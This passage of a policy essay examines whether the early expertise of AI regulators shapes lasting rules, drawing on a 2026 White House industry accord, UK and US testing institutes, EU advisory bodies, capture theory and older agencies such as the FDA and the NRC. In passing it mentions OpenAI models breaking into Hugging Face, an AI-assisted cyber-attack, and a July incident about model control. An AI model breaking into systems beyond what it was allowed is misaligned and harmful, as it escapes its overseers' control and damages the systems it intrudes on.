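The administration's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed on 29 September. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The accord calls for several layers of internal and outside checks and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stay with self-regulation.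 Trump also signed an executive order that day, which, unlike the accord, has legal force. Its purpose was to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The accord may still have lasting effects. In December the companies set dates for carrying it out and promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the promises remain voluntary. But a company that has set up a monitoring team and a board committee has some reason to prefer rules that use them. By mid-2027 the accord may therefore be harder to drop than the Biden administration's reporting rule was.

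The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. They will be able to write the next AI law, though Trump can veto it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Vice President Vance said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Moe's theory predicts that if this Congress and this president create an AI regulator together, the regulator's opponents will have helped to design it, and it will probably have divided powers or few experts of its own.

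British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could advance faster than people can control it, citing a letter from AISI. He also said that AI had assisted a cyber-attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. He wants an agreement among the G-20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His principles include transparency and independent verification of AI development. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long. His call did not give AISI any power to demand a model.

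### Whose drafts did officials use?

The accord fits poorly with the claim that officials in a crisis use the drafts they already have, because its draft was only days old and came from the head of a company that would have to follow it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had around the time of a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarises Politico's account, in which two of the people interviewed said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped to shape the text.

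This might show that a government with little technical capacity accepts a text from people who know more. But an administration that prefers self-regulation would welcome an industry draft even if its own experts had written a better one. The United States did have a government testing centre, inside the Commerce Department, but it has no part in the drafting in these accounts. If the centre proposed a stricter draft and the White House turned it down, politics explains the result, but if the centre had nothing to offer, the founding-staff reply looks stronger.

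The administration's AI task force is a better test. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 15 October it adopted a charter and asked an existing council of presidential science advisers to report on AI risk. The report covers three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Cybersecurity and biosecurity were already priorities for the testing centre when the Commerce Department relaunched it in 2025. The interest in model control is probably due more to the July incident. The task force therefore seems to have kept much of the older framing and added to it.

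The task force has 120 days, until about mid-February, to answer the questions in its charter. By then the new Congress will have been sitting for about six weeks, and its members may have their own drafts.

Britain fits the founding-staff reply best. Burnham's warning rested on an assessment by AISI's staff, and a testing institute could do independent verification. The choice of a G-20 agreement is easier to explain by Britain's turn as G-20 chair. Britain also shows that technical capacity does not always produce binding rules, since AISI's large staff has not led to a law on access to models.

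## The view that early experts can narrow the rules

Some critics accept that a regulator's first experts have lasting effects, but worry that they will narrow the rules. A regulator of a difficult technology usually has to recruit from the industry or learn from it, and may come to see problems as the industry does. Machine learning specialists may also concentrate on the risks they know how to test for, and leave discrimination or lost jobs to agencies that get less money and attention.

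### Why complexity favours industry

After the 2008 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up the largest American banks, while their opponents wanted the government to stay out. Congress took a middle course and gave regulators more capacity and power to monitor the banks. But McCarty (2013) argued in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* that when only the industry understands its products, even a regulator that wants to serve the public can end up favouring the industry.

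McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) develops the point in a formal model that includes companies, which Huber and McCarty's earlier model left out. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the field becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants. The firm will also do less safety work if it expects a tougher agency to use that work against it.

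An AI developer has less reason to build a good test of whether its models help people make pathogens if the regulator would use the test to block releases. A legislature that wants the test to exist might therefore prefer a lenient regulator, even without any bribery. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, draws out this implication of McCarty's work, but finds two of its assumptions highly questionable: that enough spending will reveal what a regulation does, and that firms fully understand the social costs of their own behaviour. AI developers often don't understand these costs. For example, OpenAI presumably did not expect its models to break into Hugging Face.

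Recruitment also affects how much regulators depend on the industry. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, quote McCarty's advice that agencies in complex fields build career paths "more autonomous from the regulated industry". They add that splitting the work between several regulators, a traditional defence against industry influence, could backfire by leaving each with fewer experts. But they don't think complexity always makes regulators dependent on the industry. American drug regulation largely avoids the problem, probably because the law requires companies to run trials to get a drug approved, and those trials produce the information the regulator needs.

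### Adopting the industry's outlook

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The usual explanations are campaign money and the promise of a job. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes a less obvious route, in which regulators come to believe that what suits the industry is good for the public. They are more likely to accept an argument from people they identify with, look up to, or know socially.

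In 2010, staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial company. An executive from another office mistook an employee of the company's existing regulator for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." Prestige also mattered, because officials who couldn't follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model had to choose between an old rule that everybody knew was crude and a new method that famous economists supported. Banks also had more time to build relationships with regulators. In early 2011 the head of the derivatives regulator estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for over 90 percent of its 475 recent meetings.

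Kwak expects the effect to be strongest where an industry has high status, shares a social purpose and many personal ties with its regulators, and makes a technically difficult product. AI fits this description well. Government testers and company safety teams often studied in the same departments, and both want to make AI safe.

It is unclear whether cultural capture has changed any AI rule. Kwak's evidence that people favour their own group comes largely from experiments, some with randomly formed groups, and the chapter has no comparable test on regulators. Ideology and elections also explain much of the financial deregulation it covers. Kwak (2016) later conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes, so the effect of cultural capture is hard to isolate.

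### What model tests leave out

A tester can count how many of a thousand hacking tasks a model completes, but can't find out in a laboratory whether an employer will use the model to drive down wages or whether a few companies will control the market. Critics fear that an agency full of testers will treat what they can count as the whole of AI risk.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter control of large technology companies, makes this case against the computing threshold in the Biden administration's executive order. The threshold, 10^26 operations, excluded every model then in use. AI Now objects that AI's risks "depend closely on the contexts within which those systems are deployed". In Data & Society's *Ensuring AI safety begins with addressing algorithmic harms now* (2024), civil liberties and labour groups, including AI Now, asked the Commerce Department to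 keep speculative risks from crowding out known harms at the new US institute. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* goes further, warning that grouping everything under "safe AI" "may narrow the aperture of solutions", leaving out surveillance and the decline of workers' power.

Researchers who study the most capable models reply that other agencies already employ people who understand discrimination, wages and monopoly, while almost nobody in government can tell whether a model would help build a biological weapon. Regulators can act against a bank that uses AI to discriminate, but no regulator supervises terrorists, so the last good chance to intervene may be before the model's release. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, makes the related argument that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and that misuse is hard to prevent once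 a model is out. AI Now's own account partly supports this division of labour by noting that existing American agencies can already regulate particular uses of AI.

I see no conflict in principle between the two positions, but a division of labour only works if somebody funds the other half of the work.

Politicians, rather than testers, narrowed the remit of the testing bodies in both Britain and the United States. When the British government renamed AISI, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration put a similar emphasis on security when it relaunched the American centre. Having security specialists on staff may have made these changes easier, but ministers and officials had their own reasons for them.

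The EU has separate advisory bodies for technical expertise and wider interests. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the Scientific Panel's expertise includes capability evaluation, cyber-attack risks and the measurement of computing power. Most of its members work in academia. An alert from the panel can trigger the evaluation of a model, whereas the Advisory Forum, which represents wider interests, can only advise.

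The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later the signatories of Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* had still heard nothing about its membership, although officials had already finished some of the work of implementing the Act. The Commission appointed 174 members on 1 June 2026, from more than 700 applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. Only 36 represent registered non-profits, which ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* describes as too few for the balance that the Act requires. Seats are a rough measure of influence, but groups that join after the early decisions have fewer decisions left to influence.

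### Moving between laboratories and government

The first two national institutes both hired from the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had led research at OpenAI. People have also moved from the institutes to the laboratories. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

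These moves create an opportunity for influence, but they don't show that any took place. Christiano had left OpenAI three years earlier and founded a non-profit that studied the dangers of AI, which doesn't suggest loyalty to his former employer. AI Now gives a more suspicious-looking example from medicine. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where he had promoted biosimilars, which Pfizer makes. But biosimilars are cheaper versions of expensive drugs, so he could have promoted them to benefit the public.

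Research on other regulators is mixed on whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials more lenient. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel reports findings that companies often prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, which would reward competence over favours. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later join the industry become friendlier to it in their last year in office.

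Testing by consent puts a subtler pressure on staff at AISI and its American counterpart. They need companies to keep giving them access, so they have a reason to avoid disputes, perhaps including some necessary ones. Even a tester with legal powers may have to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose own AI products need oversight.

### Influence on European rules

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for claims of regulatory capture. Anyone making such a claim must give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry pursued this shift deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of it.

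The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models meets some of this standard. Independent experts chaired its four working groups, which involved nearly 1,000 participants. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Two campaign groups said that technology companies had "structural advantages" and weakened the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The groups also objected to the consultancies that supported the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

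Access only provides an opportunity to narrow the rules, but there is also evidence of intent to do so. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach". The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional for developers to assess some risks, including large-scale discrimination. Members of the European Parliament urged Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025).

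Lobbying may have caused that change, but the drafters' own backgrounds may have too. A critic in Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that the work was led by academics, many of whom lacked legal expertise or experience of technical standards. The Act also ties systemic risk to what the most capable models can do, which favours risks that tests can measure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need each company's dated submissions and the drafters' reasons for each change. Meta refused to sign the final code, so it didn't get everything it wanted.

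Other participants' complaints fit the critics' theory better. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some praised the process as inclusive but said its speed and the technical knowledge needed to follow it kept people out. This exclusion could narrow a rule even if no company acted improperly.

Two earlier episodes suggest that such narrowing need not last. An expert group that wrote EU ethics guidelines for AI in 2019 had four ethicists among its 52 members. Von Knebel recounts that the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". Five years later, the AI Act nevertheless banned several uses of AI, including some forms of surveillance, though it doesn't cover military weapons. In *Byte by byte* (2023), the campaign group Corporate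 Europe Observatory described a push by technology companies, backed by major member states, to limit the Act's rules on the models behind products like ChatGPT. The final law still regulated those models.

The White House accord, which Zuckerberg drafted, is still the clearest documented case of industry influence on an AI text. The outlook of government experts played no part in it.

### Is a regulator without experts easier to capture?

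The main reply to the critics is that a lack of expertise is worse. An official who can't run a test has to trust the company's results, and von Knebel concludes that understaffed regulators depend more on the industry for information and people. Kwak similarly argues that cultural capture matters more when an agency has little capacity to handle a complex issue, because its officials fall back on trust and reputation.

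Suppose a model's true score on a danger scale is 60, but the developer has run only flattering tests and reports 40. Officials with no testers of their own rely on the 40. Officials whose testers find 60, and who weigh both results equally, estimate 50. If the testers trained in the same laboratories as the developer's staff and share half the developer's blind spots, they find 50 and the officials estimate 45. Even experts with an industry outlook therefore improve the estimate. But if the scale leaves out discrimination, better testers won't add it, and officials may move money toward a danger they can score precisely and away from dangers that have no score.

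Some evidence from older agencies supports the reply. Moss and Carpenter describe a comparison by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who found that three American health agencies with strong scientific staffs, including the FDA, were more independent of industry than the agency that regulates gun dealers. The gun lobby's political power could explain much of that difference. Wallach also objects that Cuéllar treats the FDA's 1990s attempt to regulate tobacco as obviously right, when there were honest reasons to oppose it.

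So the reply is convincing about dependence on company information, and much weaker about which risks an agency chooses to examine.

### Staffing, disclosure and cooling-off rules

To reduce both dangers, an AI regulator needs machine learning engineers and security specialists who can check a developer's claims, alongside lawyers, economists and people who have worked on discrimination or employment. The second group has to help choose which risks to examine, because it is too late to add more once the test reports are finished. Some of the engineers should come from universities or the regulator's own training scheme, as McCarty's advice implies.

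There is little direct evidence that mixed staffing prevents capture. Kwak suggests appointing internal devil's advocates, and cites an experiment in which people playing opponents in a lawsuit had to list the weaknesses of their own case. This removed their bias towards their own side and made settlements easier. Outside dissent has a worse record. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told a Federal Reserve conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable, and the Fed did not change course.

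The regulator should disclose its meetings with companies, their written comments on draft rules, and its staff's financial interests in AI developers. It should also explain which comments it accepted and why, as Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators do. Von Knebel thinks this strengthens their legitimacy, though that doesn't show that it changes their decisions. Disclosure would at least supply the evidence missing from the argument over the EU code. It does little for groups that can't afford to take part, so Canada's energy regulator pays some non-profits and individuals to prepare evidence and attend hearings.

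Cooling-off periods have the most obvious drawback. AI Now and von Knebel both warn that restricting later jobs can put off good recruits, and AI specialists have plenty of other offers. A ban on lobbying former colleagues for a year or two would restrict recruits less than a ban on working for a developer at all. New arrivals should also stay out of decisions about their last employer for a similar period. If officials do become friendlier to industry in their final year, a cooling-off period that starts when they leave would not cover that year, so the regulator should make them declare job talks as soon as the talks begin and hand over any case involving the prospective employer.

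## Do founding capacities last? Evidence from older regulators

Only regulators much older than the AI bodies can provide evidence about what lasts for decades. Historians tend to write about agencies that became powerful or failed badly, and seldom about the many that governments closed after a few years. The famous cases therefore make a strong start look more durable than it usually is. An agency's survival also doesn't show that it kept its approach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which dates to 1906, began by checking labels and now decides which medicines companies may sell.

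Even if a regulator's approach never changes, it may not have come from the founders. If officials were cautious in 1960 and still cautious in 2010, the later officials may have learned caution from their predecessors, or each generation may have faced the same punishment for mistakes. Evidence for the founding-staff view would be features that came from what the early staff knew and that lasted after the conditions that first made them sensible had gone.

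### How the FDA got its powers

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned the interstate sale of adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs, but officials could act only once a product was on the market. The Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, whose regulatory arm took the name FDA in 1930, enforced the law. The bureau's experts were mostly chemists, who could test whether a bottle contained what the label listed but had few ways to find out whether the contents cured anything.

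The rule seems to suit the bureau that enforced it, whose chief, Harvey Wiley, had campaigned for it for years. But the Supreme Court also narrowed it in 1911, deciding that the ban on false labels covered claims about a drug's identity and ingredients, but not its maker's claim that it cured cancer. Congress banned false claims of a cure the next year, but only where officials could prove that the seller meant to deceive.

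By the 1930s the FDA had begun to hire people who studied what drugs do to the body. It set up a pharmacology division in 1935 and employed a few physicians. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. FDA staff recovered most of the remaining stock, but the agency's legal powers had not kept up with its expertise. Its legal ground for seizing the drug was that an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one contained none.

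In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, describes the FDA since then as a gatekeeper whose power to keep products off the market gives it far more influence than its resources would suggest. The finished book, published in 2010, argues that the 1937 poisoning deaths don't fully explain the law. A former FDA employee, writing about the book in Asterisk, says that even before 1937 the agency wanted the power to approve drugs, and that the poisonings got limited news coverage. Most of the victims were African-American men. Public sympathy grew after a report, written with the Agriculture Department's help, drew attention to the death of a young white girl.

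The 1938 law covered drugs' safety but not their effectiveness. Reviewers still began to ask whether drugs worked, because a useless treatment for a serious infection is dangerous if the patient takes it instead of a good one. This reasoning was common by the 1950s. Reviewers also came to expect companies to test a drug first in animals, then in a few people, and then in larger trials.

When Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960, it had only seven full-time and four part-time physicians reviewing drugs. One of her first applications was for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept finding this one incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. A handful of reviewers could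 keep the drug off the market because the company had to supply the evidence and couldn't sell the drug while they asked for more.

Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to strengthen drug regulation, which the FDA had helped to draft, was then stuck in Congress. In July 1962 his subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. The new law required companies to show, through well-controlled studies, that their drugs worked, and gave the FDA authority over clinical research.

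The agency had proposed its own rules on human testing in August, two months before the law passed. The final version, issued in January 1963, divided trials into the three phases that companies still use. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few people to see how the body handles it, phase 2 tries it on a limited number of patients, and phase 3 tests it on many more.

This sequence is the best evidence in the FDA's history that technical capacity shapes rules. Reviewers already had a working idea of good evidence when a crisis gave Congress the chance to write it into law. The sequence is weaker evidence for the influence of founders, because the people who developed this idea arrived thirty to fifty years after the chemists of 1906. Marquis and Tilcsik allow for imprinting in more than one period of an organisation's life. That would fit the FDA, but a theory that treats every big reform as a new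 founding could fit almost any history.

### What the FDA kept and what it changed

The 1962 system has lasted more than sixty years. The maker of a new drug still has to show that it works and get approval before selling it. The same former employee adds in Asterisk that the agency gave terms such as "efficacy" their practical meaning, that drug companies put "regulatory affairs" departments at the centre of their organisations, and that many countries adopted the same model. This is close to Pierson's account of increasing returns, because a company that runs its research in phases benefits when every regulator it deals with expects phases.

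The FDA's approval requirement has lasted, but much else about the agency has changed. Its staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, largely because of fees from drug companies. Critics in the 1970s complained that new drugs reached Europe first, but in recent years the FDA has been the world's fastest reviewer. In 1982 it rejected a product from Genentech, a young biotechnology company that had not asked beforehand whether the agency would accept the outcomes its trial measured. Reviewers now routinely discuss such choices with companies in advance. By 2025 the agency had lost an estimated 15 percent of its employees to staff cuts, and many of its most experienced leaders had left.

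*Drug Kingpin*, Henry Miller's 2010 review of Carpenter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives a less flattering account of the FDA's caution. Miller, who spent about fifteen years at the agency, argues that an official who approves a harmful drug may face a congressional investigation and the end of a career, while one who delays a useful drug usually hears nothing about it. He also thinks officials favour policies that bring them new responsibilities and bigger budgets, whereas Carpenter puts more weight on their wish for a good reputation.

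If Miller is right, the FDA's caution is poor evidence of founding influence, since lopsided penalties would make any generation of reviewers cautious. But the penalties don't explain why the FDA demanded controlled trials in people, when it could have asked for more animal studies or several years of sales abroad. That choice fits what its pharmacologists and physicians knew.

Miller describes an experiment that suggests the method no longer depends on the agency's own staff. Between 1992 and 1994 the FDA paid Mitre, a non-profit technical consultancy, to review five supplements, which are applications to change a drug's existing approval. Mitre made the same recommendation as the FDA's reviewers in all five. The sample is small and supplements are easier to review than new drugs, but the result is what one would expect if the founders' knowledge had become a procedure outsiders could learn.

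Carpenter and Miller disagree about whether the FDA's power has lasted. Carpenter thinks it has declined appreciably, partly because American politics has shifted to the right. Miller points out that Congress has since let the agency dictate the content of drug labels and require further trials after approval. Both could be describing real changes, since an agency can gain legal powers while losing the public trust that makes them easy to use.

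### Old ideas in the response to AIDS

The FDA's reforms during the AIDS crisis are a harder test of whether founding capacities last, because patients' groups fought for them and many histories treat them as a break with the past. The agency gave seriously ill patients more access to experimental drugs and accepted indirect signs of benefit, such as laboratory results, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer.

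In *Fast Track*, Messner (2008) traces the ideas behind these rules to the 1960s and 1970s. Early access began informally in the late 1930s, soon after the 1938 law, but the agency did not put it into its regulations until 1987.

This case supports the founding-staff view less strongly than it first appears to. Officials in a crisis used concepts that the agency already had, but those concepts made the rules easier to relax. Messner's detailed case histories also show reviewers reinterpreting rules from one drug to the next, and new rules often growing out of exceptions to old ones. An agency with a long institutional memory may therefore change course faster than one without, because it has more precedents to choose from. The timing still depended on patients and politicians, who had not been pressing the FDA in the same way when the ideas first appeared.

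### Nuclear power and the duty to promote

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had plenty of experts. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project, including its laboratories, and few people outside that project knew how to build a reactor. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its plants.

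These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor about thirty miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisory committee had too little information to be confident that the plant could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. In 1957 Congress responded by requiring the committee to review every power reactor application and make its reports public. Part of Fermi 1's core melted in 1966, but the accident harmed nobody outside the plant.

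The advisers had asked the right question, but the commissioners wanted the industry to grow. More expertise would not have helped much.

By the early 1970s many people in Congress no longer trusted the AEC to police an industry it was promoting. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and split its work. Research and promotion went to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, regulations and unfinished licence cases. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The national laboratories went to the energy agency, so the NRC had to pay them for much of its research.

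The NRC also took over the AEC's main way of judging safety. Applicants had to show that a plant could withstand a fixed list of serious accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The AEC's emergency cooling rules, finished in December 1973, limited the temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). That limit was still in the NRC's rules in January 2025, the agency's fiftieth anniversary. A few months later President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, so even this inherited approach depends on political support.

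The NRC was less consistent in its use of another inherited method, which estimates the probability of different chains of failures. The AEC had paid for a large study that used this method and indicated that small leaks and human error mattered more than the standard list of accidents implied. The NRC published the final version in 1975, but critics attacked its numbers, and in January 1979 the agency withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and confused operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC gradually returned to the method and adopted it as general policy in the 1990s.

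President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found signs that the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, although Congress had removed the duty to promote nearly five years earlier. This is about the best evidence of imprinting in any of these cases, because the agency's legal purpose had changed while much of its staff had not. The evidence is imperfect because the commission was investigating an agency that had just failed, and because licensing new plants quickly also suited many politicians during the 1970s energy crisis. After the accident, the NRC tightened operator training, required better emergency plans and stationed inspectors at every operating plant site.

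The FDA and the AEC started with very different staffs, but the requirement for advance approval lasted in both fields. Aircraft makers also need advance approval, even though they do much of the checking themselves. Legal authority explains this shared requirement better than founding expertise does. Expertise had more influence on the evidence applicants had to provide, such as a controlled trial or a temperature calculation.

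### How long agencies survive

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) started the statistical research on how long agencies survive. Kaufman listed 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that only 27, about 15 percent, had disappeared by 1973. This figure overstates how durable agencies are, because it leaves out any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

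Lewis avoided this problem in a 2004 study by following all 423 agencies that were created between 1946 and 1997 and met the study's criteria. By 1997, 250 of them (59 percent) no longer existed, and the median lifespan in the data was ten years.

Lewis tested whether agencies last longer if Congress protects them from the president. Agencies created by statute typically lasted roughly 60 percent longer than similar ones that the executive branch had created by itself (a coefficient of 0.49 in a model of the logarithm of lifespan). Agencies with limits on how many appointees could come from one party lasted about 3.2 times as long as similar agencies without them, and exemption from the normal review by the president's budget office multiplied lifespan by about 4.1. Regulators had an estimated 48 percent chance of surviving for fifty years, against 25 percent for other agencies.

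These protections are legal and political, so the result fits the view that law and politics matter more than staff. It is less useful for judging whether a regulator's approach lasts, because Lewis counts an agency as gone after a major reorganisation even if another body takes over its work, as nearly always happens. The AEC therefore ended when it was split in 1974, although its regulatory staff and rulebook carried on. The FDA would count as a survivor despite its transformations in 1938 and 1962.

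A group of researchers around Arjen Boin at Leiden University asked whether protection at birth works for life. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed 63 federal bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. More than half were gone within about twelve years, and 16 still existed in 2007. In one of their models, having a board or commission in charge changed the logarithm of the risk of closure by

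3.447 − 1.851 × ln(age in years).

At two years old, a body with a board was nearly nine times as likely to close as one with a single head (an effect of about 2.2). The effect falls to zero at about six and a half years, and by twenty it is about −2.1, meaning that a body with a board had about an eighth of the risk. With only 63 bodies, the exact sizes are very uncertain, but the change of direction is a problem for anyone who hopes to design an agency once and for all. There was also no reliable link between an official closing date and how long a body lasted.

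The group's later study, *Does organizational adaptation really matter* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016), comes closer to measuring an agency's approach. It recorded changes in the published missions of 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least twenty times. Some of the 42 may not have existed long enough to change theirs, since 22 of the 142 lasted five years or less. An agency can also change its daily work without changing its mission statement. Still, the agencies varied too much to support a general rule that agencies stay as their founders made them.

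The timing of mission changes mattered more than their number. Changing the mission a year before Congress changed the law was associated with about seven times the risk of closure, while changing it two years after was associated with about an eighth of the risk. The study concludes that agencies do better to wait for Congress to act. But an agency in political trouble may rewrite its mission to save itself, in which case the danger led to the early change. If early changes do raise the risk, officials have a good reason to keep an old approach until legislators act, regardless of what the founding staff knew.

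One finding does look like imprinting. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018), which used the same 142 agencies, found that for each additional agency that existed when a new one started, the newcomer's later risk of closure was about 2 percent higher. An agency that started among seventy others therefore had about one and a half times the risk of one that started among fifty. The paper attributes this to competition for money and political support, so the lasting disadvantage has nothing to do with expertise. Agencies with budgets in the smallest quarter were also more than three times as likely to close as the rest.

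The sample leaves out bodies inside government departments. That excludes the FDA, and it would exclude the British and American AI testing institutes too.

### Brazilian regulators with similar beginnings

The survival studies don't measure what an agency's staff can do. Brazil allows a more direct test because many of its states created regulators for electricity, water and transport in the late 1990s, under similar laws and the same national legal system. In *Building Regulatory Bodies in the Brazilian States*, Cohon (2013) used interviews, documents and a survey to find out why some had become well funded and active by 2010 while others had not.

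The main comparison is between two regulators dating from 1997, one in Rio Grande do Sul, a fairly well-developed state, and one in Ceará, among the poorest. The agency in Rio Grande do Sul made a promising start and recruited qualified people through a competitive exam. But by 2010 its salaries had not risen since the late 1990s, staff kept leaving, and it still couldn't fine companies directly. Ceará's regulator had a national reputation for its work on sanitation and transport, and its highly educated staff earned the top public-sector salary.

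Cohon attributes the difference to what each agency worked on first. Ceará's regulator concentrated on electricity and water, where mayors could claim credit for better service in their own towns. Rio Grande do Sul's concentrated on highways and transport between cities, which gave mayors much less to claim credit for. Governors need mayors' help to win statewide elections, so they gave more money and authority to regulators that mayors found useful.

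This is a form of path dependence, since an early choice of work affected what an agency could afford ten years later. But it is also strong evidence against the idea that initial capacity lasts. Rio Grande do Sul's regulator started with good staff but still had its pay frozen for a decade. In Rio de Janeiro, the next governor dismissed all of the regulator's first staff.

Differences in capacity may also have affected the public. By 2010, two-thirds of the staff of Mato Grosso's regulator had entered by competitive exam, while Bahia's regulator had no permanent staff. Power cuts in Mato Grosso fell from an average of 39.8 a year in 2000 to 21.9 in 2010. In Bahia they rose from 10.7 to 11.2. Bahia still had the more reliable supply, and Mato Grosso had much more room to improve, so the regulators probably account for only part of these changes.

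The states' regulators also differed more when they were founded than would be ideal for a comparison. According to *Delegation dilemmas* (2010), electoral uncertainty, changes of government and the size of the governing coalition help explain how much autonomy 31 of them had. Some of what looks like later development may therefore reflect political differences that existed from the start.

### A verdict on the three claims

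The older cases support the view that a regulator's capacity at the start affects its first rules. Writing the drug-testing rules of 1963 and the reactor-cooling rules of 1973 took people who understood the technology, and both sets of rules reflect how those people thought about evidence. Expertise had less influence on how strict regulators were. For example, the best-informed nuclear regulator in the country gave Fermi 1 its permit.

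Some first rules last, especially where companies need permission to operate and have organised their work around getting it. In US drug regulation, approval before sale has lasted since 1938 and the phases of drug trials since 1963. But Congress replaced the FDA's original approach, label-checking, as the main protection against dangerous drugs. That took 32 years and more than 100 deaths, so a poor first rule can do a lot of harm before it is replaced.

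The claim that a regulator's starting capacity lasts has the weakest support. The FDA had eleven reviewing physicians in 1960, became one of the world's leading drug regulators, and then lost many experienced people. Rio Grande do Sul's regulator declined after a good start, and Rio de Janeiro's lost its first staff when the governor changed. The best evidence for the claim is the promotional outlook that the NRC inherited, but this concerns attitudes more than ability, and the record of it covers only about five years.

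## The British and American institutes: expertise without regulatory powers

Britain and the United States both announced their AI testing institutes in November 2023, in the week of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They had nearly the same job and hired from the same small group of researchers, and neither could require a company to hand over a model. Three years later, the directors of the British institute, AISI, are writing public letters to the prime minister about the dangers of AI. The American institute, CAISI, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its test results.

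Three years is too short to test a claim about how agencies develop over decades. But if an agency's founding capacity determines its later course, two institutes that began so similarly shouldn't have diverged this much so soon, unless they were less similar than they looked.

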